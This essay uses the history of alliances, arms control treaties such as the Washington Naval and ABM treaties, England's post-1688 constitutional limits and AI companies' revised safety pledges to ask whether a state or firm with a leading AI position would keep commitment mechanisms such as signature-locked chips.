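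Nieman and Gibler doubt that democracy itself makes states more reliable allies. They argue that democracies tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody calls on their alliances and they have few chances to break them. Even allies of a powerful democracy sometimes prepare for the possibility that it won't defend them. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Joe Biden promised to defend every inch of NATO territory, yet Poland raised its military budget by 60 percent and asked to host American nuclear weapons.

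### Promises that nobody tests

Estimates of how often states honour alliances have ranged from under a quarter to about three-quarters. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, attributes much of this range to differing definitions. Early studies measured how often states joined their allies' wars and found rates of 27 and 23 percent. Later researchers read the treaties and found that many had promised only to consult or stay neutral, which raised the figure for 1816–1945 to 74.5 percent. When Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003, the figure fell to 50 percent, and to 41 percent for alliances that promised military defence. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimated that states had fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. They too found lower reliability after 1945 among alliances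 with several members, but a few closely related cases account for it.

All these studies share a selection problem. An alliance enters the data only when a war breaks out, so the studies leave out the alliances that work best, by deterring attack. By Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's measure, the United States has not fulfilled a single alliance commitment since 1945, even though most of its alliances have endured. Storm cites the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American forces helped Taiwan without going to war with China. A measure that counts only fighting alongside an ally excludes this kind of help.

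A lock would raise the same difficulty. If peace lasted ten years under a lock, observers could not easily tell whether the leader had been unable to escape it, had been able to but chose not to, or had never wanted to.

Compliance rates also reflect which treaties states choose to sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. A promise to forgo a decisive strategic advantage would require a great deal, so the record of the average treaty probably overstates how well such a promise would hold.

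### Arms control

Arms treaties resemble AI commitment mechanisms more closely than alliances do, because the parties are rivals who promise to give something up, but there are far fewer arms treaties than alliances. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) compares agreements on non-nuclear forces since the First World War. The successes tend to be obscure. Norway still keeps Spitsbergen demilitarised under a 1920 treaty, and Turkey still enforces the 1936 rules on warships in the Turkish Straits, including during the present war in Ukraine.

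Lippert studied 19 agreements and found that those that gave a separate body real authority to carry them out generally succeeded. The involvement of outside states mattered most. This favours a lock whose keys several governments hold, although the correlation between authority in general and success was weak. Success also meant mainly that the rivals did not go to war over the issue, which can happen simply because neither side wanted to fight.

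Lippert also found that agreements preserved the existing military balance in 22 of 29 cases. The stronger state sometimes accepted a smaller advantage but never less than parity. An AI leader would therefore probably insist on a commitment mechanism that left it ahead, which would not reassure a rival that fears the lead itself.

Germany after 1919 is a clear case of a state outgrowing limits. The Treaty of Versailles held its army to 100,000 men, and Germany secretly evaded the treaty's limits through the 1920s. In March 1935 Adolf Hitler announced conscription and an army several times the permitted size. Britain and France had ample warning and were still strong enough to act. They protested, but in June Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build more ships than the treaty allowed. Germany had never had much wish to keep the limits, because the victors had imposed them. Still,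 the case shows that being able to see a breach achieves little when other states would rather not respond.

### Japan and the naval treaties

Japan accepted limits on its navy through negotiation. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it could keep three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each keep. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships.

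Japan had grown stronger since 1922, but its industry was still a fraction of America's, and it was bound to fall behind in an unlimited building race. Its government had changed more. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi in 1930, months after he had pushed the London treaty through over the navy's objections. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932, and opponents of the treaties then forced their supporters out of the navy's senior posts. The new leadership wanted parity. This fits Leeds's finding about changes in policymaking better than the idea that Japan had outgrown the treaties.

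In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required for withdrawal, so the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. Its designers used that time to work on the Yamato class, battleships of nearly twice the permitted tonnage, and it began building the first in heavy secrecy in 1937. It had already built cruisers that complied with the London treaty but could take larger guns later, and support ships that it could quickly convert into aircraft carriers. American intelligence knew that Japan was leaving the treaty but still badly underestimated the Yamato.

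The United States responded to Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaty. Congress had already authorised building up to the treaty limits in March 1934, before Japan gave notice. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that let them relax their own limits if Japan stayed out, and they used that clause to allow bigger guns and then bigger ships. The first new American battleship still took three and a half years to build. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the fleet by about 70 percent.

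That response then became a reason for war. Japanese planners expected their fleet to drop from about 70 percent of the American one in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944, and an American oil embargo was draining Japan's reserves. Japan, which had left the treaty, launched a preventive war against the United States in December 1941, while it still had a chance. Supporters of temporary locks want the rival to have time to respond, but the leader may see a response strong enough to restore the balance as another power shift.

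### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Each could defend two sites, a limit later reduced to one. The treaty deliberately kept both countries vulnerable so that neither would be tempted to strike first.

The treaty survived a serious violation. In 1983 American officials spotted a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade it. Moscow denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) observes that success in resolving such disputes often depends more on politics than on technique, and above all on whether the parties still think arms control serves their security. On balance, both governments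 still thought so in the 1980s.

By 2001 the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia was poor, and American planners worried more about a few missiles from North Korea or Iran. Conservatives in Congress had wanted to end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty since the 1980s. President George W. Bush, who had campaigned on missile defence, gave notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. The United States could leave without violating the treaty, which allowed either party to withdraw if it judged that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Most international agreements contain procedures for ending them, as Helfer (2012) notes in *Terminating Treaties*.

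Russia responded mildly at first to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, and in May 2002 the two countries signed a new treaty on warhead numbers. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, a treaty that had never been fully ratified and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons and presented them as an answer to American missile defence.

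Russia could take sixteen years because the American advantage, though real, was far from decisive. By the end of that period, the United States had deployed 44 long-range interceptors against a Russian force of around 1,550 deployed warheads. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a rival would act if it expected to lose its deterrent within months.

The damage to trust may have lasted longer than the military effect. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration* (2026) argues that the withdrawal seriously reinforced Moscow's suspicion that Washington wanted strategic superiority. New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). A commentary in The Strategist argues that the system still worked and that states chose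 to leave it, but this would do little to reassure a rival deciding whether to trust a commitment mechanism.

Lippert describes what can happen when a weaker state gets no limits on a stronger rival. In his account, Russia spent years seeking agreements to restrain what it saw as NATO's growing strength, and Putin decided to invade Ukraine once it was clear the West would not grant them. Many scholars would put more weight on Putin's ambitions in Ukraine itself. But if Lippert is even partly right, refusing every limit is also dangerous.

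### England after 1688

The best-known commitment that lasted is a domestic one, the English Crown's acceptance of limits on its power after 1688. Seventeenth-century English kings extracted forced loans and often failed to repay their debts on time. In 1672, Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million of debt. Lenders had no way to make a king pay. After Parliament's supporters drove out James II in 1688, the new monarchs accepted that they could not tax or suspend laws without Parliament's consent, and judges later gained protection from dismissal by the Crown.

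North and Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), argued that these changes made the government's promises believable. Their main evidence is that lenders changed their behaviour. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to about 3 percent in the 1730s. A government usually can't borrow more at lower rates if lenders expect it to default.

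Critics have questioned both the timing and the cause. *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (Clark, 1996) found no sign in returns on land and other private assets that investors felt safer after 1688. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) showed that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades and moved mostly with wars. *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (Stasavage, 2007) found that borrowing costs also depended on which party was in power. Lenders were more reassured by the Whigs, whose supporters included many government creditors, than by the Tories, although both parties governed under the same constitution.

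In *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, Pincus and Robinson go further and argue that the written rules of 1688 were mostly not new, but that the balance of power had changed. The Crown needed money every year for its wars with France, only Parliament could supply it, and Parliament now met every year.

The critics are more convincing about why the promise lasted. North and Weingast themselves rely on a threat, since Parliament had just shown that it could remove a king. A rule that the king could have repealed alone would probably have failed, as earlier ones had. The rules still helped, because they made a breach obvious and gave opponents something to rally around. Acemoglu and Robinson's warning that elites can rebuild lost power by other means also applied to the Crown, which kept considerable influence by handing out offices and pensions.

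The English state grew enormously in the eighteenth century by borrowing and taxing, which also increased the number of people with money at stake and made the Crown more dependent on Parliament. The constraint on the Crown therefore became stronger as the state grew. An AI leader would be bound in this way only if it increasingly needed something from its partners as it grew, such as chips, signatures or markets, but better AI might let it do without them.

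### AI developers' promises

AI companies have already revised safety commitments as their models improved and competition increased. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, as its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised for models that might help people make dangerous weapons. Days earlier, however, it had narrowed the policy's security standard to exclude some threats from insiders. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause on its own if safeguards fell behind. All three companies published their changes, but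 they needed no outsider's consent and gave no notice period. These promises had the weakness that Hobbes described, because each company could repeal the rules it had made.

### What a lock would change

Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by giving notice. A treaty cannot physically stop a government from building a battleship or an interceptor, so a government that wants to leave has little reason to hide the decision itself. A chip that needs other governments' signatures to run would remove that lawful way to leave. This might stop a leader that was only mildly tempted, but it might also push a determined one into secrecy, and its rivals would lose the warning that a formal withdrawal gives. A mechanism that allowed withdrawal after long notice could therefore be safer than one that didn't allow it at all, provided rivals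 could still respond when the notice came.

The larger difficulty is that none of the states that outgrew a commitment came close to a decisive strategic advantage over everyone it had made promises to. In each case the other side could still resist, because the United States had shipyards, Russia had missiles and Parliament controlled taxes. Leeds and Savun's statistics are even less useful for judging large shifts, since they record only whether power changed by more than a tenth. This evidence gives a rival reason to expect that a growing leader will want to revise its commitments, but it includes no example of a leader that could do so without fearing anyone's response.
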